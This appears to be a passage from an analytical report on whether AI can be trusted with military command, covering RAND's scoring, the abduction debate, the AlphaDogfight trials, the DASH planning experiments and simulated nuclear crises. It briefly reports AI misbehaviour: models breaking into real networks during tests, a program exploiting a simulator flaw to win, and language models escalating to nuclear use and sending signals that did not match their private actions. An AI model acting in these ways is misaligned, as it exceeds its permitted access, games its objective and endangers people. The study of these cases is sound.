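The team asked AI researchers to rate how important each capability is for each problem characteristic, using a nine-point scale for all 80 combinations. The experts then read and discussed each other's answers and could revise their own. Forty-nine took part, but only 25 stayed for the last round. The experts judged 36 combinations extremely important. They rated robustness extremely important for nine of the ten characteristics, and assuredness for seven.

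The team then calculated how well an AI system suits a problem by multiplying the problem's score by the system's score for each of the 36 combinations and adding up the results. For chess, AlphaZero got 33 and alpha-beta pruning got 85, although AlphaZero is the stronger player. Alpha-beta pruning is an older method that looks ahead and skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. Walsh and colleagues explain that their method is for real-world uses, where people need to understand and verify a system. A low score is therefore a reason for an army to hesitate before using a system, but it is weak evidence that the system would perform badly.

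RAND concluded that command and control is very different from the games researchers use to develop AI, and that it needs different AI systems and tests. These conclusions don't rule AI out of command. RAND recommended combining methods. In one experiment, a program had to identify targets from the air using an unreliable sensor. A version that relied on reinforcement learning alone could not cope with the noise, but one that also took recommendations from a set of expert rules could.

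The findings about AI systems have dated much faster than the findings about war. RAND scored ten systems, none of them a large language model. AlphaZero got 0 for robustness because it could not carry knowledge from one game to another, and 0 for data efficiency because it needed an enormous number of practice games. A general-purpose model of 2026 can attempt a new task from written instructions and give reasons for its answer, though those reasons may not reflect how it reached the answer. Assuredness is still a problem, as shown when Anthropic's models broke into real networks during tests. But a better model does not change the conditions behind the C2 scores, such as the number of past rescues or the harm a mistake can do.

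### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explained in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) why scarce data and unclear goals matter so much. They divide a decision into parts that AI affects differently. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether an attack would succeed. Judgment determines what the possible outcomes are worth. In the standard theory of decisions, the value of an action a is

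V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Prediction supplies the probabilities P, and judgment supplies the values U.

Suppose an attack tonight would take a bridge with probability 0.7, and waiting two days for reinforcements would raise this to 0.9. Taking the bridge tonight is worth 100, and failing to take it is worth 0, so attacking tonight is worth 70. If the bridge would still be worth 90 in two days, waiting is better, at 81. If it would be worth only 50, because the enemy will have escaped across it by then, waiting is worth 45 and the army should attack. The predictions are the same in both cases. Records of past attacks on bridges can't settle what this bridge will be worth, because that depends on why the army wants it.

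Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning has made prediction cheap, which makes its complements, good data and clear judgment, more valuable. Businesses that use AI successfully usually have both. An online shop has millions of past sales and knows that it wants more of them. War often provides neither, so how far an armed force should automate depends on the task:

| | Clear judgment | Difficult judgment |
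|---|---|---|
| Good data | Automate the decision | Combine people and machines |
| Poor data | Automation would be premature | Leave the decision to people |

Moving supplies can belong in the top left. RAND reports that in the 1991 Gulf War, a planning program helped the US military get tanks and heavy artillery to Saudi Arabia three weeks sooner than it otherwise could have. Goldfarb and Lindsay put strategy and command in the bottom right.

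RAND's scores suggest that many staff tasks belong in the bottom left, where the goal is clear but the data are poor. Tomahawk planning, for example, scored 0 for unclear goals and 3 for scarce data. This may be the most dangerous combination, because an army with a clear goal can easily write a scoring rule and train a program to do well by it without noticing that the training data do not represent real operations. The army in the brigade example did much the same.

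General-purpose models have since weakened the condition about data, because they can do some tasks with few or no examples. They may also weaken the condition about judgment. A model that had read all of a general's past orders might predict how much the general would value the bridge, which would turn part of judgment into prediction. But this would work best in familiar situations, and less well for goals that, as Payne noted, commanders discover only during the fighting.

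It is also hard to leave prediction to AI and judgment to people. In *Automating the OODA*, an article about the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, Johnson argues that restricting AI to tactical decisions would do little to contain its effects on strategy. A program's decision about when a ship should fire at an approaching aircraft is tactical, but it could widen the war if the aircraft belongs to a neutral country.

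Lindsay later joked in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that war at machine speed is always ten years away. The joke has dated because, by Lacey's account, AI has greatly sped up targeting. Goldfarb and Lindsay's conditions have held up better because they specify what to check before automating a task, rather than predict that automation will fail.

### Hunter and Bowen's argument

Hunter and Bowen do make that forecast. Much of their picture of war comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War* (1832). Clausewitz used the word friction for everything that makes real war harder than war on paper. He illustrated it with a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a journey in four or five hours, but finds no fresh horses at the next station, then a bad road, then darkness, and is finally glad to find any bed at all. In an army, any one of thousands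 of people can cause a delay like this. He also thought that a fog of uncertainty hides three quarters of what a commander has to act on.

The argument in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* runs roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning is inductive. It finds patterns in past cases and projects them onto new ones.
2. War offers no stable pattern to project, because of friction, chance and an enemy who adapts.
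3. Commanders therefore need abduction, or reasoning from clues to an explanation.
4. Induction cannot do the work of abduction.
5. So no amount of data or computing power will make AI good at command.

Hunter and Bowen apply this to small battles as well as grand strategy. In a passage quoted in The Daily Beast's *The Military’s Recruitment of AI Has Already Begun*, they predict that AI will remain "a halfwit tactician as well as a 'moron strategist'". They add that skill at chess does not make a program good at planning to storm a fortification. They make an exception for tasks with clear rules, such as the Aegis system's defence of ships against missiles.

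They are right that success at chess doesn't justify an inference to command, because chess has so little in common with storming fortifications. But they also claim that no evidence could ever justify that inference, because machines of this kind cannot be capable of command.

### Does war offer patterns to learn?

Some patterns in war are stable because the enemy cannot change them. A shell flies a certain distance, tanks need fuel, and soldiers who have not slept for three days make mistakes. The enemy can change other patterns at will. Fuel trucks gathering behind the front are a good sign of a coming attack until the enemy realises that somebody is counting them and sends empty ones.

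Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data and computing can help find, such as what type of vehicle appears in a photograph. A mystery, such as what the enemy commander intends, may stay unsolved no matter how much data arrives. Command involves both, so step 2 is true of some of its tasks and false of others.

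Hunter and Bowen also rely on a pattern, because they predict what future wars will demand of commanders from "the nature of war", which they know from past wars. Clausewitz held that this nature never changes, an idea that Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, calls an article of faith that is constantly on trial. Hunter and Bowen could reply that only very general features of war, such as uncertainty and the enemy's freedom to act, are stable. This is reasonable, but a model trained on military history could learn those features too.

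They support step 2 with a point from logic, that war is "undecidable". A problem is undecidable if no procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case. One of their sources is a 2019 proof about the card game Magic: The Gathering, which implies that no program can determine the winner from every possible position. But as far as anyone knows, people can't do this either, and many still play Magic well. Similarly, an AI commander would only need to plan about as well as a good general, who also has no method that always finds the best plan.

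A similar dispute concerns general AI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, examined a book that argues general AI cannot succeed because nobody can perfectly model the human mind. He replied that the argument shows only that general AI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible.

### Can a trained system reason by abduction?

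Machine learning is inductive in the sense that training fits a network to examples. But a system's training does not determine how it solves problems. AlphaZero learned from past games which positions tend to win, but during a game it also works out from the rules where each move could lead, which is closer to deduction. Other AI systems, including six of the ten that RAND scored, do not learn at all, so an argument about machine learning does not apply to them.

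The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave abduction its name. In his account, someone observes a surprising fact, sees that a certain hypothesis would make it unsurprising, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The Duke of Wellington described this habit in generals as guessing what was on the other side of the hill. Following Larson, TechTalks' *Abductive inference* calls abduction the blind spot of AI.

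Pfaff disagrees and thinks AI is especially valuable in a headquarters because it can support abduction. In his invented example, an AI model detects enemy armoured vehicles that are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest the vehicles are either a feint or a screen for something valuable, such as air defences. The model then searches for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit one explanation or the other.

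In this example people supply the hypotheses and the machine helps to choose between them. Choosing is the easier half of abduction, and Bayes' theorem is enough for it. Suppose the staff give the feint a probability of 0.6 and the screen 0.4, and that supply trucks would appear with probability 0.1 behind a feint and 0.6 behind a screen. If trucks appear, the probability of a screen rises to

0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.8

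Programs have done this kind of reasoning for a long time. Ataraxos does something similar in Stratego when it guesses the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved.

It is harder to think of an explanation that is not yet on the list. The armoured vehicles may have run out of fuel, which would explain both their ragged spacing and the arrival of supply trucks. The calculation would still put the probability of a screen at 80 percent, because nobody included this possibility. If AI could never add to the list, Hunter and Bowen would be right about an important part of command.

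Language models do add to such lists. A programming agent that meets an unfamiliar error message suggests a possible cause, tests it and tries another if it was wrong. This is small-scale abduction, and it happens many times a day in ordinary software work.

### A new idea in mathematics

Stronger evidence that AI can form new ideas came on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude could not have taken that suggestion from an existing proof, because generations of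 mathematicians had failed to find one.

Suggesting a route to a proof, which is deductive, differs somewhat from explaining a surprising fact, but both require a promising guess that the evidence does not determine. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that machine learning can only repeat what worked before. However, it came from a mathematician and a model working together, so it does not show that a model can choose the problem and the approach by itself.

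An AI's proof settles much less about war than about mathematics, because mathematicians can check a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the result with several checking programs the next day. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), an attempt to write the proof out for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called unreadable. People can therefore rely on the proof without understanding it, but a general has no program that can confirm a baffling plan of attack will work.

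Suppose that only one in 1,000 of a system's ideas is right. A perfect checker that tests 5,000 of them has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that is right. If the checker also passes 1 percent of the wrong ideas, only about 9 percent of the ideas that pass are right. With no checker, an idea picked at random has a 0.1 percent chance of being right. The same system could therefore be very good at mathematics but useless at planning attacks.

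A simulator is the closest thing an army has to a proof checker, but it will pass any wrong plan that exploits the simulator's errors. The other option is for officers to judge whether a plan looks convincing, which is less stringent than checking a proof in Lean. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, similarly points out that a check in Lean is far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

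AI has done worse with hypotheses that are harder to check. The agents that did open-ended research settled on a hypothesis too early, and Claude Mythos 5 kept treating a real network as a simulation. A commander who stuck to a first guess like this would be easy to deceive. These systems did abduction badly, as people sometimes do, but that does not show that a machine cannot do it.

Step 5 therefore fails as a general claim. More data and computing, together with reinforcement learning, have already produced systems that form useful new hypotheses. Hunter and Bowen were writing about the narrow AI of 2023, and their notes describe general AI as existing only in science fiction. A weaker version is still true. More data of the wrong kind, such as further battles in a flawed simulator, cannot help. Pfaff adds that even relevant information can make people less certain, by widening the range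 of probabilities that fit the evidence.

### Where do commanders get their judgment?

If learning from past cases disqualified a machine from command, it might disqualify generals as well. They learn from their own service, exercises, military history and teachers who learned in the same ways. Clausewitz thought only experience of combat reduces friction, and warned that an army will not always have such experience. Hume's problem of induction also applies to a general who expects the next battle to resemble earlier ones.

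People are born with some abilities, and Peirce thought that evolution had given the human mind a talent for guessing right. This would explain why people often need fewer examples than machines do. But an inherited talent also comes from past cases, namely those the general's ancestors faced, and few of those cases involved modern weapons such as artillery.

A human commander has some relevant experience that a model lacks. Generals know first-hand what fear and exhaustion do to people, including enemy commanders. Armies also have a long but patchy historical record of how officers trained in peacetime performed in war. An army that promotes a colonel after an exercise can compare the colonel with many earlier ones, but it has no earlier agents to compare with the brigade agent. This is a good reason to trust the colonel more for now, though an army could gradually reduce this difference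 in evidence by recording how AI systems perform.

Gerras and Hill (2025) disagree with Hunter and Bowen and argue that military AI is poised to surpass even the most experienced commanders. Both pairs compare AI with the best human intuition, and it is hard to establish how good that is. Hill and Blair cite Grant's march on Vicksburg as superior judgment that others could not follow. Pfaff suggests it may have been a gamble that Grant took under political pressure to avoid defeat. A single victory is consistent with both explanations, so historians who infer genius from Vicksburg face the same difficulty as an army that infers strategic ability from its AI agent's wins.

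### Which differences weaken the inference?

A difference between games and command weakens the inference from success in games to competence in command only if that success depended on something command lacks. Exact simulation is the clearest case, because a program can practise on the same game it will play, but no one can give it an exact simulation of a real attack.

Changing conditions also make past success weaker evidence of future performance, especially when an enemy causes the changes. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was a poor guide to its results against an opponent trained to beat it, and an enemy in war has much stronger reasons to look for weaknesses.

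Incomplete information is a weaker objection now that programs have beaten the best human players at poker and Stratego. But a Stratego player knows which 40 pieces the opponent started with, while a commander may not know that a new weapon exists, so success at these games does not carry over to every kind of ignorance.

Unclear goals weaken the inference from games to full command, which includes choosing what to fight for, much more than they weaken the inference to staff work, where the aim is given. High stakes do not make a system less capable, but they do mean that an army should demand more evidence before relying on it.

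None of these differences rules out the inference in principle. To rule it out, a critic would have to identify something that people can do and that no machine could do with the same evidence. The arguments from abduction and undecidability do not identify such an ability. By law, only people have the authority to command, but lacking that authority does not make a machine's plans worse.

The differences are matters of degree, so the strength of the inference varies from one C2 task to another. Adding RAND's ten scores gives StarCraft II 12, Tomahawk planning 14 and nuclear retargeting 27. The first two totals are close but have different makeups. StarCraft II gets a third of its points for speed, which suits a computer, while Tomahawk planning gets its highest score for scarce data, which puts a computer at a disadvantage. An army could reduce the scarcity by recording more missions and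 testing the program on them. Nobody can collect real cases of nuclear retargeting first, and that task scored the maximum for both stakes and changing conditions.

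## What has AI shown in military simulations, exercises and flight tests?

Since 2020, American researchers and officers have tried AI on tasks much closer to military command than Go is. They have had it fly a fighter, direct a brigade, plan air strikes and play national leaders in a nuclear crisis. Most of these tests took place in simulators or exercise rooms, so their results still have to be extrapolated to real operations.

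### From a simulated dogfight to a real aircraft

In August 2020, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials. Eight companies had built AI pilots for a simulated F-16 fighter. The winning program, by Heron Systems, then won 5–0 against an experienced Air Force pilot, who flew in virtual reality (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021, *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*).

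Five rounds against one pilot is a small sample. A program that beats this pilot 55 percent of the time would win all five rounds about one time in twenty.

The rules also favoured the AI. The simulator gave it the exact position of the other aircraft at every moment, whereas a real pilot must track an opponent by eye and with imperfect sensors. Each fight was one against one, at close range and with guns only. Heron's program often won by flying almost straight at the pilot and firing just before the two aircraft passed each other. Air Force rules forbid this in training because the aircraft might collide, but a collision in the simulator could not hurt anyone.

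Goldfarb and Lindsay's two conditions for automation, good data and clear judgment, help explain the result. The simulator supplied unlimited accurate data, and the organisers had settled the judgment beforehand by setting the goal of shooting down the other aircraft. Real air combat rarely meets both conditions. A pilot may not know whether a distant aircraft is hostile, and may have to decide whether shooting it down is worth the risk of a wider war.

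DARPA then tested AI pilots in flight, which few other projects in this field have done. It used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots who can take over. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, against simulated opponents, and DARPA reported some differences from the simulator's results but no major problems. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other. The programs had to follow safety rules that had not applied to Heron's program. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

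The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights, which is good evidence that AI can manoeuvre a real fighter safely at close range. DARPA did not publish who won, so the flights are no evidence that the 5–0 score would hold in the air. At most, they support further close-range training fights in the same aircraft with a safety pilot aboard. The amount of new software also suggests that the method worked outside the simulator because engineers adapted it flight by flight.

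The US Air Force is testing uncrewed fighters, called collaborative combat aircraft, that are meant to accompany crewed ones. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that one took part in the programme's first live-fire test in July. In October, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to another of the uncrewed aircraft in flight, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). Goecks and colleagues had seen the same division of labour as a possible lesson of AlphaDogfight, with people handling strategy and AI handling routine manoeuvres. The evidence fits this arrangement fairly well, because AI pilots have shown they can manoeuvre, and a person still makes the decisions on which they have not been tested.

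### An artificial commander

The victories at StarCraft II and Dota 2 encouraged the US Army Research Laboratory's project on AI for command, which closely resembled the brigade example. Goecks and colleagues trained "artificial commanders" to lead a brigade-scale attack named TigerClaw, which they built in two simulators. The attackers had to cross a wadi (a desert riverbed) with only a few crossing points, defeat the defenders and control certain places.

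The first was StarCraft II itself, with a new map and military symbols. The game's marines stood for infantry and its siege tanks for armour or artillery. The researchers took weapon ranges from public sources but had to estimate how much damage each unit could inflict and survive, choosing values to make the fight challenging for both sides. The program earned 10 points for crossing the wadi or destroying an enemy unit, and lost 10 for retreating or losing a unit.

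After training, the program fought 100 battles against an opponent built into the game. For comparison, one person played 10. The program scored slightly better than this person and lost fewer units.

The second simulator, OpSim, is a planning tool that connects to the Army's command software. The program trained on 212,000 OpSim battles in 44 hours. Each battle simulates an eight-hour mission, so fighting them one after another in real time would take almost two centuries. The researchers compared the program with rules that military experts had written from doctrine, the army's official guidance on how to fight. The table gives the averages.

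| Who commands the attack | Attackers' losses | Defenders' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from doctrine | About 4 | 5.4 |
| Trained program | 0.4 | 8.4 |

The program achieved this by attacking only with tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, and keeping its more vulnerable units out of the battle.

Goecks and colleagues write that their programs "significantly outperform both human and doctrine-based baselines". This fairly describes the OpSim result, but over ten games of StarCraft II the program did about as well as a single human player, which they call "comparable".

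They tested each program on the same attack it had trained on, so the results don't show how it would handle different ground or a different mission. No human commanded the defenders either, so nobody was looking for a weakness like KataGo's. An earlier air-defence study they describe had a similar limit. Its program won more often than human experts did, but only against attackers whose routes and formations were fixed or random.

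The problem in the hypothetical brigade example actually occurred in their early experiments, when a program learned to exploit a simulator flaw that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. In a mission that depends on a few crossing points, such a flaw could remove most of the difficulty. The researchers warn that people often find such tricks only after training, when they examine the program's behaviour closely. They add that a program that exploits flaws can also help engineers find and repair them.

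The scoring also reflects a judgment about how to weigh losses against gains. Under the StarCraft II rules, a program that loses one unit to destroy two earns 10 points, regardless of what a human commander would think of the exchange. Goecks and colleagues acknowledge that their programs sacrifice units when this raises the final score, and that penalties for losses are hard to balance against the other goals.

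Given the OpSim result, it is reasonable to expect that the same method, retrained, would beat doctrine-based rules in other attacks simulated in OpSim. A staff could also use such a program to look for plans worth discussing. Applying the result to a real brigade would require evidence that OpSim's losses match those of real combat, which the experiments were not designed to provide.

### Air plans in seconds

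The US Air Force has compared AI with military staff more directly. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers have about two weeks to build tools for one part of an air commander's work. The tools then propose plans, called courses of action, for invented problems, and the Air Force compares the results with those of people working without AI.

| Experiment | People without AI | AI tools | Quality of the AI's plans |
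|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | No figures published | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people overall; 70% valid in one case |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans usable | Under one minute | 97% usable for the best tool |

DASH 2 was about choosing the best available weapon for each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples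 with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan that proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather.

Both accounts can be true, because people make faulty plans too. But a tool that makes mistakes at the same rate as people and produces far more plans will also produce far more faulty ones. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 plans for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 would be faulty, and an officer who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours to check all 300. The tool could show the officer only its five best plans, but then the officer would depend on its ability to rank plans, which is different from its ability to generate them.

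DASH 3 produced the most impressive figures. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools planned for fuel, timing, risk and routes, and the best of them got 97 percent of its plans right against 48 percent for people. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) why nobody should read this as a general comparison of AI with military planners:

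- The problems were deliberately outside the staff's normal training. Most knew air operations, but some problems concerned electronic signals or a drifting Navy ship, and one participant had only two years' training.
- People and tools received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of weapons data. People forgot or misremembered some of this under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it.
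- The company behind the best tool had prepared the documents for its software by adjusting every spreadsheet and rewriting the text.

Henley adds that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so people introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. The comparison also involves a selection effect, because seven teams took part and the 97 percent is for the best tool, while the 48 percent is for people in general. Neither account includes the number of plans used to calculate the percentages, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error.

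Still, the gap between 97 and 48 percent is large, and the unfamiliarity of the problems is partly a point in the AI's favour, because staffs in war also meet problems outside their training. A tool that can process 20 pages without losing any details would help them. The results support letting such tools draft options for a staff that checks them, if the problems are similar and somebody has prepared the data as carefully. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching a plan that units can carry out.

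The 2026 experiments have so far added more evidence about speed than about quality. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund on a "significant acceleration" in a two-week experiment in May, but the analysis is still under way. However, the test problems are becoming more like those commanders face. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), officers describe scenarios in which the rules of engagement change during the fighting, and Ohlund wants to present "complex, ambiguous problems" with no perfect answer. Such problems would test an AI adviser better, but they would also make a figure like 97 percent harder to produce, because experts may disagree about which plans are good.

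### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, who had proposed that AI advise on strategy as an "oracle", has since tested language models as strategists. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Every turn had three stages:

1. The model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
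2. It predicted what the opponent would do next.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

The models chose from a list of 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. They saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, with no numbers ranking them. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

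| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so 7 percent is a single case. Both of GPT-5.2's full wars came from simulated accidents that made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent.

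News of the study spread with a figure of 95 percent, but people have used it to describe different things. In the paper, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it in a similar way. League and Dawson, who ran their own wargame, cite it as the rate of tactical nuclear use. That may be close to right for the games as a whole, because Belshaw's *It's so over* repeats a summary by Payne in which almost all games involved tactical nuclear weapons, and a game counts even if only one side used them.

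Behaviour changed sharply between scenarios with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The win rates changed as well:

| Wins and losses against other models | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Someone choosing an adviser from the first column would have picked Claude and rejected GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 did best under deadlines. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the result.

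The models made the same kind of mistake about each other. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly shown restraint, and its opponents expected this to continue in the final turns. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 attacked on that same turn. Gemini had generalised from many turns in which GPT-5.2 had time to wait to one in which it did not.

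League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result at first. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson gave that side the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

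League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the models' dispositions, cause escalation. They contrast this with Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie's explanation, which is that the training texts are full of coercive strategy and nuclear theory and contain relatively little about calming a crisis. The two explanations are compatible, since a tendency learned from such texts might appear only when a model has something to win. Payne's results are also evidence that the game doesn't explain everything, because his three models crossed the nuclear thresholds at different rates under the same rules.

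The evidence is too limited to settle this. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. If they ran one three times and saw no war, the true rate of war could still be as high as 63 percent, since even at that rate three runs would all avoid war one time in twenty. Fifty runs without a war would lower this limit to about 6 percent. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and they say they do not know which difference mattered. To find out, researchers could run the same models with and without an objective, and with and without a list, many times in each combination.

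Payne's games had no human players, so they don't show how people would behave. He cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models can ever replace human players. People hold grudges, forget things and know less than a model does, and a wargame that leaves this out is a poor guide to what human leaders would do. This is a strong objection to using games played by models to forecast a crisis between people. It matters less if the aim is to learn how a model would advise leaders, because the model itself then needs testing.

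Payne partly has the second aim in mind. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but armed forces already use such models to support decisions. His results and League and Dawson's show that a deadline or a stated objective may make a cautious model aggressive, so anyone who wants to use a model as an adviser should test it under both. The results are not enough to estimate how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Concluding from a simulated war that a model would be a dangerous adviser requires the same kind of premises as concluding from a simulated victory that it would be a good one. A model may have treated the crisis as a game in which only winning counted, and developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones.

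### A staff that trusted the machine

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises from July 2025 in which the US Army War College observed how officers behave when a language model helps them. The officers used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In one exercise, a team planned operations for the US Army in the Pacific. As soon as the rules allowed, it asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players realised this only thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They call this anchoring, in which a first suggestion keeps influencing people after they have reason to drop it.

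In the other exercise, officers training as strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Afterwards, the lead facilitator noticed that nobody had considered Taiwan, which was absent from the scenario, the students' papers and Donovan's responses. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude, as Hunter and Bowen did, that such models cannot reason by abduction.

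The exercise does not support such a general conclusion. The students missed Taiwan too, and that does not show that people are incapable of abduction. The facilitator relied on a pattern learned from past cases, noticing the gap by comparing this class with earlier ones and remarking that students had stopped mentioning Taiwan once it was in the news less often. GPT-4o was also an old model by the end of 2026, and later models have suggested new ideas in mathematics.

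The observation about anchoring will probably stay relevant for longer, since it concerns people as much as the model. A better model might even make anchoring worse, because officers who have seen fifty good plans in a row may not check the next one.

Wilcox and Metcalf accurately call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", since it comes from one team and one class. It can support a warning to other staffs who use such systems and a hypothesis worth testing. They advise planners to think about a problem before consulting the AI. An army could test this advice by giving the same flawed plan to some teams at the start and to others only after they had drafted their own, then counting how many teams in each group found the flaw.

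## How much evidence would justify delegating a decision to AI?

Delegating a decision to AI means letting its choice take effect without a person deciding each case. How much evidence this requires depends on what happens when the AI is wrong. A week's trial might be enough to justify letting a program order spare parts for trucks, but not letting it fire at aircraft.

### A threshold that depends on the stakes

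Suppose that acting correctly gains B compared with doing nothing, acting wrongly loses L, and the AI is right with probability p. Acting is then worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is better than doing nothing only if

p > L / (L + B)

If the program orders the right part, a truck returns to service four days sooner. If it orders the wrong one, returning the part costs about as much as one day without the truck. With a loss of L = 1 and a benefit of B = 4, the threshold is 20 percent, so a program that is right half the time would be worth using.

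Now suppose the program decides whether to shoot down an unidentified aircraft near a border. Destroying a spy drone is worth 1, while destroying an airliner, which would kill hundreds of people and risk war, is a loss of 9,999. The threshold is 99.99 percent. Nobody can measure such a loss precisely, but even halving it lowers the threshold only to 99.98 percent.

Acting on weak evidence can be justified even when the stakes are high. If a missile strike would kill 200 sailors, and firing at a false alarm would only waste an interceptor worth far less than one life, the ship should fire even when an attack is unlikely. This helps explain why navies automated missile defence long before anyone proposed putting AI in command of troops.

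In this formula, p is the chance of success at the target task. An advocate who sets p to the brigade agent's 95 percent is instead using its chance of winning a simulated battle. Learning theory provides no way to convert that figure into p without results from real attacks.

### Comparing AI with a human decider

If the AI doesn't make the decision, a person usually will, so the AI should be compared with that person rather than with doing nothing. Suppose a clerk orders the right part 90 percent of the time and the program 85 percent. By the figures above, the clerk's orders are worth 3.5 on average and the program's 3.25. The army should still delegate if the clerk can use the time saved on each order for work worth more than 0.25.

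Comparing error rates can mislead when the AI's errors differ in kind from a person's. If an officer is wrong in 2 percent of cases and each error does 10 units of harm, the average harm is 0.2 units per decision. If a program is wrong in only 1 percent of cases but each error does 50 units of harm, the average is 0.5.

A program can outperform a person and still be too unreliable to be given a decision. If firing on an aircraft requires 99.99 percent accuracy in identifying it, an officer who is right 99 percent of the time and a program that is right 99.5 percent of the time both fall short, and neither should fire without more information.

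On the other hand, comparing AI with people can make delegation much easier to justify where people often fail. If officers get a routine task wrong one time in twenty, an AI only has to do better than that, and a fairly short test can establish whether it does.

### Why rare disasters are hard to rule out

If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, its chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

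(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

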